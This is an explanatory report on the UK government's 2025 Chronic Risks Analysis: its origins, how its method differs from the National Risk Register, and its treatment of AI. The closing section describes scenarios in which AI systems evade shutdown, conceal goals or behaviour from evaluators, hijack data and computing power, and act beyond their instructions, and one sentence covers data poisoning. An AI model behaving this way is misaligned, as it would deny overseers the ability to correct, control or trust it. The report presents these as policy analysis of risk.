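# The UK government's Chronic Risks Analysis and its treatment of artificial intelligence

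## What the Chronic Risks Analysis is and where it came from

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (CRA) is a 132-page public assessment of 26 long-term risks to the United Kingdom, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance and artificial intelligence (AI). The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government departments, wrote it jointly with the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), the office of the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. The document's web page, the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), describes it as the government's first bespoke assessment of medium- to long-term risks.

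The Cabinet Office and GO-Science intend the analysis for resilience practitioners (including those in voluntary organisations), businesses from small firms to operators of critical infrastructure, academics, and policy makers. Households get a link to a separate advice site. A workshop exercise near the front is for organisations. A group picks several of the risks, at random if it has time, and writes short scenarios in which those risks combine. The group then follows one scenario up to twenty years ahead and works out what the organisation should change now.

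The 26 risks fall under seven themes:

| Theme | Risks |
|---|---|
| Security | Terrorism; serious and organised crime; fraud and illicit finance |
| Technology and cyber security | Cyber threats; end-to-end encryption (listed, no assessment); reliance on digital platforms; dominance of global technology companies; AI |
| Geopolitical | Challenges to international institutions; state threats |
| Environmental | Climate change; biodiversity loss; competition for critical minerals; pollution and environmental degradation |
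| Societal | Demographic change; disproportionate impact on vulnerable persons; disinformation and misinformation |
| Biosecurity | Antimicrobial resistance; animal diseases; foodborne diseases; plant pests; engineering biology; collection and use of human biological data |
| Economic | Reliance on global supply chains; emerging financial systems; skills shortages and mismatches |

Each assessment takes up four or five pages. AI gets four, the same as plant pests.

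### Chronic and acute risks

The government uses "chronic risk" to mean a continuous, long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, community, way of life or national security. One example is antimicrobial resistance, in which the organisms that cause infections slowly evolve to survive the drugs that doctors and farmers use against them. An acute risk, such as a flood, is a discrete event that needs an emergency response.

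Acute risks have had their own assessments for much longer. The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is a classified document for government departments and local emergency planners. The National Risk Register (NRR), first published in 2008, is its public version and scores each risk for likelihood and impact. The CRA accompanies the register but does not score risks.

Chronic risks also make acute ones worse, which is a large part of the reason to study them together. Climate change brings more of the weather that causes floods and wildfires. A pandemic that arrived after antibiotics had stopped working could kill many more people through secondary bacterial infections. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) gives both examples, and adds that chronic risks generally, but not always, unfold over a longer time than acute ones. The response is a more reliable way to tell them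 apart. Ministers deal with a chronic risk by changing policy or operations, and with an acute one by deploying emergency services and crisis teams.

The same subject can therefore appear in both the register and the CRA. The 2023 register has an entry for a major outbreak of foot and mouth disease, and the CRA has one for animal diseases in general. Similarly, terrorist attacks are classed as acute risks, and changes in the nature of terrorism as a chronic risk. Listing AI as a chronic risk does not imply that it could never cause a sudden emergency.

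### The publication date

The government published the CRA on 8 July 2025 alongside the main announcement that day, its new strategy for national resilience, called the Resilience Action Plan. It also released a progress report on biological security and an update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry. Pat McFadden, who was responsible for resilience as Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a Cabinet Office minister, announced the CRA to Parliament in a written statement titled *UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2025).

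Earlier official documents could easily lead readers to misdate the analysis to 2024. In a progress report of 4 December 2023, the UK Government (2023) said it had identified a number of key chronic risks and that more detail would be available in 2024. On 19 February 2024, GO-Science updated the page of an older project, the UK Government's *Resilience to long-term trends and transitions to 2050* (2022). It added that the government was setting up a process for assessing chronic risks "such as antimicrobial resistance, climate change and Artificial Intelligence", and that this assessment was ongoing.

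No public version appeared in 2024. In January 2025, the UK Government (2025) reported in its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry that it had shared a classified assessment of chronic risks across departments and would publish a public-facing version soon. The published text also includes evidence that was not available in 2024, such as the job vacancy figures for January to March 2025 used in its assessment of skills shortages.

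### From the Lords inquiry to the first edition

The public argument for such a document goes back at least to a parliamentary inquiry. In October 2020, during the pandemic, the House of Lords appointed the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning to examine how the government assesses and plans for national hazards. The committee heard 85 witnesses, took evidence on AI as one of its case studies, and had access to a restricted version of the NSRA. *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, its report of 3 December 2021, found that the government's process "fails to account for interconnected or cascading risks and chronic or long-term risks".

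Much of the trouble was that the NSRA then looked only two years ahead. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office's civil contingencies secretariat, defended this to the committee, saying that officials can give a more nuanced account of a risk over a short period and are less sure how it will develop over a longer one. Sir Patrick Vallance, then Government Chief Scientific Adviser, disagreed. "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer," he told the committee.

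The committee agreed with Vallance. A risk that builds slowly may be unlikely to cause an emergency within two years but still do great damage over twenty, so a ranking based on two-year likelihoods will put it near the bottom or leave it out. Witnesses from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, added that some risks, especially technological ones, can go from unlikely to likely very fast. They wanted assessors to examine this "velocity" as well as the risk itself.

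The committee recommended a five-year horizon with annual reassessment. It also recommended 15-year assessments of chronic risks and several other kinds of risk, to accompany the NSRA. It wanted the government to publish far more of what it knew, but did not ask for a separate public document on chronic risks. Hargreaves's objection about uncertainty never received a full answer, and the CRA contained no likelihood estimates.

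The UK Government (2022) published its Resilience Framework, a plan for strengthening the country's resilience by 2030, on 19 December 2022. In it, the government accepted that acute and chronic risks need different planning and that the same process does not measure both equally well. It promised to distinguish more clearly between the two when considering them, but did not commit to two separate assessments. It also committed to considering chronic risks within the NSRA itself, and stated that the NSRA already included both kinds of risk.

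That last statement is hard to reconcile with the August 2023 register, where officials wrote that the 2022 NSRA, finalised in autumn 2022, no longer included chronic risks. Perhaps the decision to remove them had already been taken and the Framework's wording was out of date. Either way, the split was complete by the summer of 2023.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had commented on the Framework and asked for something close to the eventual Chronic Risks Analysis. It argued that even a five-year horizon would miss some chronic risks of catastrophic or existential scale, and that these needed a horizon of 15 to 25 years and possibly a separate register. It also wanted extreme risks from AI, climate and biosecurity to feature more prominently.

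AI's position was still unsettled in the 2023 register. The register's main entries cover 89 acute risks. Officials removed the chronic risks that had appeared in the 2020 edition, explaining that a register of emergencies would be more usable for resilience practitioners. They covered chronic risks in three pages of the chapter on method instead, where they described AI as "another risk being examined by the government", with implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". Their examples of possible harm were more misinformation and disinformation, and a loss of economic competitiveness if the country handled the technology badly.

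Four boxes follow, on climate change, antimicrobial resistance, serious and organised crime, and AI. The first three include figures for the scale of the problem: 1.2°C of warming in the UK since the pre-industrial period, an estimated 7,600 UK deaths a year from resistant infections, and at least £37 billion a year in costs from organised crime. The AI box has no such figure. In it, officials acknowledged "a range of potential risks" and uncertainty about the technology's transformative effect, but wrote mostly about policy: the 2021 National AI Strategy, a planned global summit on AI safety, and a promise to set up a central function to identify and monitor AI risks. Four months later, in the December 2023 progress report, the government listed AI as a chronic risk without qualification.

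The government had removed chronic risks from its main public assessment, and for nearly two years after the 2023 register it had no full replacement. Meanwhile, GO-Science had paused its own project on how long-term trends might affect a selection of the NSRA's acute risks, and was supporting the new process instead.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, put pressure on the government to finish the analysis. The third recommendation of its first report, published on 18 July 2024, asked the UK government and the devolved administrations to assess long-term risks as well as short-term ones and to consider how the two might interact. The Labour government, which had taken office two weeks before the report, counted the chronic-risk work towards this recommendation in its January 2025 response. In a July 2025 update, the UK Government (2025) also counted the published CRA towards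 it, calling the CRA the "first ever public analysis of chronic risks in the UK".

The previous government was already running the process at least seven months before Hallett reported, so the inquiry should not get credit for the idea. Her recommendation added a public commitment on which the new government had to show progress.

### Status and the next edition

The CRA does not set policy. The government presents it as a complement to existing plans and strategies, and says it does not attempt to predict the future. Each assessment includes examples of mitigations, meaning measures that might reduce the risk, but the government warns on the methodology page that these "may not represent current government policy". Some are things the government has done or is doing, but a measure's inclusion does not prove that it is still in force or commit the government to it.

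The government also wrote in the introduction to the public version that it does not necessarily aim to keep a regularly updated view across all the risks. It does seem to have planned updates to the classified version, which it described in January 2025 as something "to be updated as new evidence emerges". If officials have made those updates, departments may now be working from newer assessments than the public one.

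McFadden promised a new edition "before the end of this Parliament". The Institute for Government's *Calling a general election* explains that a Parliament dissolves automatically on the fifth anniversary of its first meeting. This one first met on 9 July 2024, according to East Suffolk Council's *UK parliamentary general elections*, so it must end by 9 July 2029, with a general election no later than 15 August. The second edition could therefore come four years after the first and still meet that deadline.

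The change of prime minister has not restarted this timetable. Andy Burnham took over in July 2026 without a general election (ABC News, *Why Britain is getting a new prime minister without a general election*, 2026), and the same Parliament continued. Within days he told the BBC that there would be no early election before 2029 (Mahmood, *Andy Burnham rules out calling an early general election*, 2026). The deadline is therefore likely to fall in 2029, provided Burnham's government keeps a promise that a minister made under the previous prime minister.

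### The missing assessment

End-to-end encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, is one of the 26 risks listed, under technology and cyber security, but the body of the document contains no assessment of it. In a note marked by an asterisk in the list, the government describes encryption as a rapidly evolving risk with wide-ranging implications for national security and public safety, and says that analysis of its short-term and long-term impacts is "under review".

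The CRA therefore contains 25 assessments, although its methodology page says there is one for each of the 26 risks. Officials gave no further reason for the omission and did not say when the review would end. They had probably done some of the work already, because encryption still appears on the last page, in a diagram of how some chronic risks affect groups of people. Like most of the risks in that diagram, it has no explanatory note.

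## How the method differs from the National Risk Register's, and why AI has no score

### How officials score an acute risk

The UK government published the latest edition of the register, the *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026. It covers 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. The government's *Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a companion for new readers, outlines the scoring. The register's 2025 edition describes the scoring more fully and includes thresholds that the guide omits.

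Each risk has an owner, usually the department with day-to-day responsibility for the subject. The owner first writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The rest of the assessment covers only that scenario. For river flooding, for example, officials score a two-week flood in a large urban area that knocks out services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

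The owner then estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, or the next two years for malicious risks such as terrorism and cyber attacks, which change faster. Estimates for natural hazards are based mostly on data and modelling. For attacks, officials weigh the attackers' intent and capability and the vulnerability of their targets. The resulting percentage falls into one of five bands.

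Impact also gets a score from 1 to 5, which covers seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The deaths and costs below are the 2025 edition's examples of what each score means.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
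| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Panels of experts from government, industry, charities and universities then challenge the owner's figures. Each panel has an independent chair, according to the Cabinet Office's July 2026 progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*. Finally, officials plot the risk as a dot on a matrix of likelihood against impact. On each risk's own page in the 2025 edition, lines extending from the dot showed how uncertain the scores were.

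The pandemic entry is a good example of the method. Its scenario is an outbreak of an unknown pathogen, "disease X", that causes symptoms in up to half the population. Because a pandemic is not malicious, officials assess its likelihood over five years. They put it at 5–25%, which scores 4. The impact score is 5, since a disease that spread so widely would pass the threshold of 1,000 deaths even if it killed only one patient in ten thousand. These scores put the pandemic near the top right corner of the matrix, in a box it shares only with the failure of water infrastructure.

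The labels for these numbers can mislead. The guide labels the pandemic's 5–25% likelihood "High", but on the intelligence community's standard scale, which the register also uses, that range is "highly unlikely". Both labels make sense because nearly everything in the register is improbable, so 5–25% is high by comparison.

### How officials assess a chronic risk

The CRA has no equivalent of the worst-case scenario. The Cabinet Office and GO-Science chose the 26 risks by consulting experts inside and outside government, and their methodology page gives no threshold for inclusion. The government printed the list in the 2025 register about six months before it published the analysis.

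For each risk, the team gathered published evidence and asked academics and other departments to challenge it. It then used futures methods, which explore several possible futures without predicting one. The team used existing government scenarios where suitable ones were available and ran workshops otherwise. The last step was impact mapping, which charts each risk's direct effects on other risks and on vulnerabilities, such as groups of people who are easily harmed.

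The assessments follow a common template. For example, the one on skills shortages starts with a definition and then gives current evidence, including 781,000 job vacancies across the UK in early 2025 and a vacancy rate of 8% in adult social care, compared with just under 3% in the wider economy. It then lists example vulnerabilities (rural and coastal areas struggle to attract highly qualified workers), example mitigations, and the additional benefits of acting. A section on the future separates short-term trajectories from longer-term uncertainties, and a final diagram shows connections to other chronic and acute risks.

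The difference from the register is easiest to see in the section on the future. One of the short-term trajectories for skills is that AI could gradually replace accountants. The next bullet point is that AI may make accountancy more productive without entirely replacing them. The UK Government does not say which it thinks is more likely. That is reasonable for a planning workshop, because an organisation can prepare for both, but someone deciding how many accountants to train would want at least a rough probability.

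### Why AI has no score

The government does not score or rank AI or the other chronic risks because, it says, they are systemic and enduring, which makes "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments less effective". It does not explain how this applies to any particular risk, but trying to place AI on the register's matrix shows the difficulty.

The owner would need to start from a single scenario. The Cabinet Office's July 2026 progress report describes "large, overlapping risks" from AI and other new technology to the economy, jobs and social trust, and gives deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video) as one example. A scenario in which AI puts many people out of work has little in common with one in which deepfakes turn communities against each other. The score would therefore apply only to the scenario the owner chose, not to AI as a whole.

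Likelihood is harder to score. The register needs the chance that something will happen at least once in a given period, which only makes sense for an event with a start. People already use AI, both well and badly, so the chance that it will "occur" in the next five years is 100%. The same is true of climate change and organised crime. If every entry scored 5 for likelihood, the scores would not help planners compare them. The owner would also have to choose between the two-year and five-year periods, although AI's possible harms include deliberate attacks, accidents, and economic changes that don't fit either category well.

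An impact score would then depend heavily on the period over which the owner counted the losses. Officials can add up the deaths and damage once a flood ends, but the losses from a gradual decline in public trust accumulate for as long as the decline lasts. Someone would also have to decide how much of the decline to attribute to AI.

These are good reasons not to place AI as a whole on the matrix, but weaker reasons for leaving out particular events that AI might cause. In February 2026, a parliamentary question asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Dan Jarvis (2026), then a Cabinet Office minister, did not say that it would. He said that the government already treated AI as a chronic risk and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register,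 which included loss-of-control scenarios.

Officials have therefore already written scenarios of roughly the kind that a National Risk Register entry starts from. A percentage likelihood for one of them would be very uncertain, but the Register includes other events with little history from which to calculate one. For example, the 2026 matrix puts the likelihood of a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve the UK or its allies at 1–5%.

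The government has also scored chronic risks before. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published guidance for an earlier National Security Risk Assessment. In that guidance, officials told risk owners to write the scenario for a chronic risk, such as modern slavery or child sexual abuse, as an increase or decrease over a set period. This converts a continuous problem into a change that either happens or does not. For AI, this might mean estimating the chance that losses from AI-enabled fraud will double within two years.

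That approach needs a baseline, and AI as a whole has no single quantity whose growth could represent the risk. It also measures only change, so a serious harm that stayed constant would look like no risk. It could still work for individual harms with decent statistics, such as fraud.

### What is lost without scores

Risks without scores are hard to rank. A department that has the resources to work on only one more of the 26 cannot tell from the CRA whether to choose AI or plant pests. The government says on the methodology page that the terminology in the assessments "highlights the seriousness and importance of these risks", but it does not define those terms. In the register, by contrast, "highly unlikely" corresponds to a range of percentages.

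Without scores, it is also harder to track changes in the government's assessment of a risk. The failure of water infrastructure had an impact score of 1 in the 2025 register and 5 by July 2026, because further analysis had found much greater effects on essential services. Anyone who compares the two editions can see the change and ask whether spending has followed it. When the second CRA appears, readers will have to compare its wording with that of the first to judge whether the government has become more worried about AI.

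The water example is also an argument against scores. Each point on the impact scale means roughly five times as many deaths, so a jump of four points in eighteen months suggests that one of the two scores was badly wrong. A score for AI would probably be less reliable than either, and planners might still trust it.

Long-term risks can be compared without probabilities. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) uses a survey of more than 1,300 experts to compare the outlook for global risks in 2026, up to 2028 and up to 2036. Such a survey measures opinion, and experts can all be wrong in the same way. But the Cabinet Office and GO-Science were already consulting experts and could have asked them to rank the 26 risks by expected harm over twenty years, an exercise the published method does not include.

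### What the impact mapping found

The CRA comes closest to ranking risks by counting their connections. For the impact maps, officials drew an arrow wherever one risk directly affects another risk or a vulnerability, and marked it as reinforcing if the effect makes matters worse or diminishing if it makes them better. The register's method has no equivalent of the diminishing arrow. Officials stated in the older guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the national assessment does not consider the opportunities a risk presents.

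Challenges to international institutions, such as a loss of cooperation between countries, had the largest number of direct effects on other risks and vulnerabilities. Countries that do not coordinate find it harder to deal with climate change, terrorism, organised crime or the regulation of new technologies. State threats had the most connections in total, counting effects in both directions, and 11 of their effects were on acute risks, including biological and conventional military attacks on the UK. Terrorism, cyber security and climate change tied for second.

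The dominance of global technology companies affects 19 risks and vulnerabilities but is affected by only two chronic risks. Competition for critical minerals affects 14 and is also affected by two. The UK Government concludes that progress on other risks will do little to reduce these two, so they need their own measures. By contrast, many other risks contribute to harm to vulnerable people, which directly causes few others, so the government recommends acting on the risks that contribute to it.

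The government does not name AI among the most connected risks, and it published no count for AI. This part of the document presents AI as a technology with both benefits and dangers, and gives one example of a benefit, which is that AI and engineering biology together could help design new vaccines.

AI's absence from the top of these lists is weak evidence that it matters less. A count gives every arrow the same weight, so a slight effect on foodborne disease adds as much to the total as a large effect on cyber security. The totals also depend on how officials divided up the subject. Cyber threats, disinformation and digital platforms are separate risks in the CRA, and AI's influence on each counts as one arrow, even if it leads to many further effects. The map is most useful for deciding which risks to examine together, and is little help in judging how much harm each would do.

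### How AI enters the acute register

AI almost certainly has no entry of its own in the 2026 register. The 2025 edition had none among its 89 risks, and the Cabinet Office's press release for the new edition, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), mentions none among the seven additions. In the accompanying guide, the government again gives "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as an example of a chronic risk that needs a separate method.

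AI can still influence the scores through the risk owners. At every update of the national assessment and the register, owners must provide evidence of how chronic risks appear in acute events and worsen them. Jarvis (2026), in *National Security*, described this duty to Parliament in March, citing climate change and global supply chains as examples. The July guide also names AI. Similarly, in its first Health Security Risk Assessment, the UK Health Security Agency treats antimicrobial resistance as a driver of several other health risks over the next five years.

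Cyber attacks are the government's main example of an AI-related risk that the duty covers. According to the guide, AI can automate the launch of attacks, which makes them faster and more efficient and lets less skilled people carry them out. The press release links the new entries for cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI. The guide also lists another new risk, "digital resilience failure", under technology and AI. This entry builds on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, which began with a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike and was not an AI incident.

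The table gives the 2026 scores for these risks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks.

| Acute risk | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Digital resilience failure | 5–25% | Significant |
| Disruption of data infrastructure | 5–25% | Significant |
| Cyber attack on data infrastructure, water infrastructure or police systems | 5–25% | Moderate |
| Cyber attacks on infrastructure (average of several scenarios) | 5–25% | Moderate |
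| Larger-scale CBRN attack | Under 1% | Catastrophic |
| Medium-scale CBRN attack | 1–5% | Significant |
| Smaller-scale CBRN attack | 5–25% | Limited |

Some of these positions are very uncertain. The likelihood of the digital outage could range from 1% to more than 25%, and its impact from moderate to catastrophic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The data infrastructure scenario is more specific. It involves a sophisticated attack on one or more data centres where several companies rent space. Recovery would take days to weeks, and some information would take years to restore.

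None of the scores separates AI's contribution from other factors. The averaged entry for cyber attacks had a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact in the 2025 register, and it has the same ratings in 2026, although the government believes that AI has made such attacks easier. Better defences may have cancelled out the effect, but the likelihood could also have tripled, from 7% to 21%, without changing the score.

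The scores for medium-scale CBRN attacks did change, with likelihood falling from 5–25% to 1–5% and impact rising from moderate to significant. The guide attributes changes in the state and terrorist assessments to further evidence, without mentioning AI. Owners of these risks have the same duty to consider AI, but much of what they submit presumably stays in the classified assessment, so outsiders cannot check whether AI changed any score.

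## What the analysis says about AI, and what it leaves out

The CRA's AI assessment, "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)", defines AI as machines performing cognitive functions such as learning, reasoning and problem-solving. It focuses on frontier AI, meaning cutting-edge, highly capable models that can perform a wide range of tasks, but notes that many of the risks also apply to other systems. The definition mentions large economic and social benefits and three lasting challenges: advances that outpace safety measures, misuse, and disruption to society and the economy. The rest of the assessment has plenty on misuse and disruption, but very little on what might happen if safety measures fall behind.

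### Harms, safeguards and benefits

The Chronic Risks Analysis begins its discussion of AI with a short history. Better machine learning, more computing power and larger datasets made AI more capable. Only a few large companies had the data and computers to take advantage of this, and they came to dominate the market.

The analysis then describes the harms, most of them in a sentence or less. A model that learns from biased data can make unfair decisions, and a lack of diversity among developers may make this worse. Attackers can skew a model's outputs by inserting harmful material into its training data, a technique called data poisoning. Officials attribute growing concern about privacy and copyright to the use of personal data in training, which makes sense for privacy but not really for copyright. People can also misuse AI to produce convincing disinformation, commit fraud, create child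 sexual abuse material or carry out cyber attacks that they previously lacked the skill for.

The economic harms are less direct. If businesses automate cognitive work and employ fewer people, the government will collect less income tax. Wider use of AI could also increase inequality between countries and consume more energy.

The Chronic Risks Analysis does not estimate the size of any of these harms in its AI assessment, but it includes some relevant figures elsewhere. The fraud assessment includes an estimate of 3.9 million offences in a year, and the skills shortages assessment cites a forecast that automation will affect up to a third of UK jobs.

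All three example mitigations are organisations or research programmes. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models and advises governments on their risks. The NHS AI Lab brought health providers together with academics and technology companies. The Laboratory for AI Security Research, announced in 2024, involves universities, intelligence agencies and industry in work on cyber resilience. None deals with job losses, lost tax, copyright or energy use, and none is something a council or small business could adopt. By contrast, the assessment of cyber threats recommends Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme open to any organisation.

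The benefits include economic growth, better work-life balance, faster medical diagnosis and new drugs. Officials add that measures to assure AI could help with an ageing population, illegal online material, disaster recovery and green technology. They also expect safe use of AI to increase tax revenues. Job losses could reduce income tax at the same time, and officials do not say which effect they expect to be larger.

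The Chronic Risks Analysis describes two short-term trajectories in its section on the future. Disinformation made with AI could increase mistrust of government, the media and technology companies, especially among people affected by job losses. Easier access to AI, particularly to open-source models, could also help less sophisticated attackers.

The two longer-term uncertainties are AI's effect on jobs and a possible arms race. AI could cause unemployment and reduce training opportunities in some sectors, but it could also create new roles and open up others by reducing the skill they require. Countries seeking economic and military advantage could enter an AI arms race, which would make it harder to agree on how to manage misuse.

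### AI's links with other risks

The AI assessment ends with a diagram of seven example connections, five with chronic risks and two with acute ones.

| Linked risk | Type | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and organised crime | Chronic | Makes gangs more effective and harder to detect, and lowers barriers to entry |
| Fraud and illicit finance | Chronic | Makes false information more convincing and automates fraud on a larger scale |
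| Disinformation and misinformation | Chronic | Makes false content more convincing; AI is also a subject of misinformation |
| Disproportionate impact on vulnerable persons | Chronic | Biased data causes harm, and job losses could increase inequality |
| Dominance of global technology companies | Chronic | Companies that own frontier AI gain capability and power |
| Cyber attack | Acute | Allows more sophisticated attacks |
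| CBRN attack | Acute | Could help someone design a biological weapon |

The last row describes the most serious harm in the assessment, yet biological weapons appear only in the diagram, not in the main text.

In the CRA's engineering biology assessment, the UK Government lists large language models among the developments that have made the field's tools easier to use. It also warns that, in the short term, malicious actors could combine AI with engineering biology to make weapons. In the assessment of human biological data, it raises the possibility that a future AI system could find patterns in such data that help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. The terrorism assessment cites the UK Government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, on AI's potential to help design biological weapons.

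The diagrams in at least seven other assessments, those on terrorism, digital platforms, demographic change, plant pests, engineering biology, human biological data and skills shortages, show a link with AI that AI's own diagram omits. Neither the AI diagram nor the state threats diagram links those two risks, although the text describes how states could use AI for surveillance and for disinformation that undermines social cohesion. The diagrams are meant only as examples, so these omissions are not errors. But an organisation that reads only the AI assessment will miss many of the connections that officials identified.

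These other assessments are also often more concrete. The one on organised crime describes AI-generated videos of the consumer finance journalist Martin Lewis that criminals used to promote scam investments. The disinformation assessment covers deepfakes. The cyber threats assessment quotes the National Cyber Security Centre's 2024 judgement that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, though unevenly. That wording is much firmer than the "could" and "may" used in the AI assessment.

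The analysis also covers many of AI's benefits elsewhere. AI could take on some care work as the population ages, tutor children whose families cannot afford private lessons, and help banks detect money laundering. Farmers can use it to spot plant diseases, although the diagram that shows this use also includes a warning that someone could use AI to engineer plant pathogens.

### Augmentation or replacement?

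The AI and skills assessments are hard to reconcile on jobs. In the AI assessment, officials suggest that frontier AI could lead to more collaboration between people and machines "rather than full automation". In the skills assessment, they suggest that AI could gradually replace software coders and analysts as well as accountants. Both are only possibilities, so they don't strictly contradict each other.

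A bigger problem is that the analysis is inconsistent about when jobs will be lost. The UK Government treats the scale of job displacement as a longer-term uncertainty in the AI assessment, but lists the replacement of coders and accountants as a short-term trajectory in the skills assessment. Even within the AI assessment, the government assumes in its short-term trajectory on mistrust that job losses will already have affected some people. Someone planning a workforce from the AI assessment alone would probably expect to have more time.

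More recent government work is closer to the skills assessment. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) on 15 June 2026, contains five scenarios developed with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In the mildest, progress in AI slows after 2028, but AI still writes nearly all code by 2030. Job losses and hiring cuts mostly affect junior staff, with software engineering, customer service and accountancy among the hardest-hit fields. In another scenario, unemployment rises to recession levels. GO-Science does not estimate how likely any scenario is, and all five assume that the UK government does not intervene, so they are weak evidence about how many jobs will go. But they do suggest that plans for the next few years should allow for AI replacing some coders and accountants.

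### The age of the evidence

The AI assessment's only statistic is that the computing power used to train AI models "is currently doubling every 3-4 months". The figure comes from the *Future of Compute* review, which an independent panel completed in 2023, so it cannot show how fast training compute was growing in July 2025. The assessment also does not specify whether the figure refers to the largest models or to AI models in general.

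Because the rate is so high, an error in the doubling time quickly becomes a very large error in any projection. Doubling every four months means growing eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two, while doubling every three months means growing 16-fold in one year and 256-fold in two. The Government Office for Science treats future growth as uncertain, and in two of its scenarios a shortage of computing power slows progress after 2028. Planners should not use the CRA's figure as a current growth rate.

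The other sources are also fairly old. Of the 14 footnotes in the AI assessment, eight cite work from 2023 or earlier, including a 2020 paper on how models improve with scale. The other six cite later government publications, including the AI Opportunities Action Plan twice. The assessment therefore cites no independent research published after 2023. This matters more for AI than it would for plant pests, because AI changed a great deal between 2023 and 2025.

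The effect is clearest in the description of what AI can do. Officials mention generating content, passing exams and creating images from text. Their source is *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which the UK government's GO-Science wrote in 2023. AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, often got stuck in loops then.

AI agents have since become far more capable. Officials at the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) cite tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In March 2024, the best models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take people about four minutes. By February 2026, they succeeded as often on tasks that take people 12 hours. GO-Science cautions that the result applies to one kind of task and does not imply the same autonomy on other kinds. The CRA came out well into this period, but its AI assessment does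 not mention agents.

### AI outside human control

The most important omission is the possibility of an AI system acting outside human control. In the AI assessment, harm comes from people misusing AI, from flawed data, or from the economic effects of businesses adopting it. The Chronic Risks Analysis does not discuss a system that pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or one that resists being corrected or switched off. It comes closest in the remark about advances outpacing safety measures and a reference to "serious and novel security risks".

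GO-Science had already sorted future risks from frontier AI into eight categories in the 2023 paper. The CRA's AI assessment clearly covers three of them: new capabilities for malicious people, poor performance such as biased decisions, and effects on society and the economy. It leaves out loss of human control, unintended outcomes when AI systems interact, and overreliance on systems that people can no longer do without.

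The UK Government went further in that paper and considered whether AI could threaten humanity's existence. It found too little evidence to rule this out, but reported that many experts thought it highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, a system would have to gain control over something critical, such as weapons or financial systems, and then defeat attempts to stop it. The paper lists capabilities that would make this more likely, including evading shutdown, cooperating with other AI systems, and behaving differently in training than in use. It also suggests precautions such as tripwires that detect unintended behaviour and shut the system down. The CRA's AI assessment cites the paper only for its account of what AI can do.

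The 2023 paper also contains five scenarios for 2030, and officials seem to have used some of them in the CRA. One features a public debate about the future of work and education, and another describes how hard it is to reach a global consensus on managing misuse in the long term. Both ideas appear in the AI assessment in very similar words. In a third scenario, autonomous agents hijack data and computing power to complete their tasks. In a fourth, evaluators cannot tell whether a highly capable system is concealing things because it knows that they are testing it. The AI assessment mentions neither the hijacking nor the possible concealment. Officials may have thought them too speculative, but they gave no reason for leaving them out.

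By June 2026, GO-Science gave the subject much more prominence. It listed among its key findings that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms" without government intervention, and that systems operating outside human control could do significant harm even if their capabilities don't improve dramatically. One of the six main uncertainties behind the new scenarios includes whether AI will remain controllable.

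| Scenario for 2030 | Progress in AI | Control over AI systems | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Agents sometimes surprise their operators, for example by deleting emails | Limited losses, mostly junior roles |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Rogue systems cause outages, gather resources and evade shutdown | Significant layoffs in exposed sectors |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Systems generally act as intended | Overall unemployment stays stable |
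| Transformation Economy | Continues | Systems generally act as intended | Unemployment at recession levels |
| Take-Off | Accelerates | Systems with concealed goals control critical systems | Widespread losses |

People lose control of AI in two of these futures, but capabilities accelerate rapidly in only one of them. In the other, Open Frontier, progress has slowed, but powerful models are widely available and their safeguards are easy to remove. Government Office for Science officials therefore think rogue systems could plausibly become a practical problem without AI surpassing human experts at nearly everything.

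Ministers have since started to prepare for such incidents. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Minister for AI Kanishka Narayan (2026) warned of serious incidents in which AI agents "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions". He made the statement on behalf of the Cabinet Office.

He announced that officials were planning how the government should respond when agents cause serious harm. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a Cabinet Office press release from the same day, explains that existing plans might not be enough because an incident involving agents could move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle.

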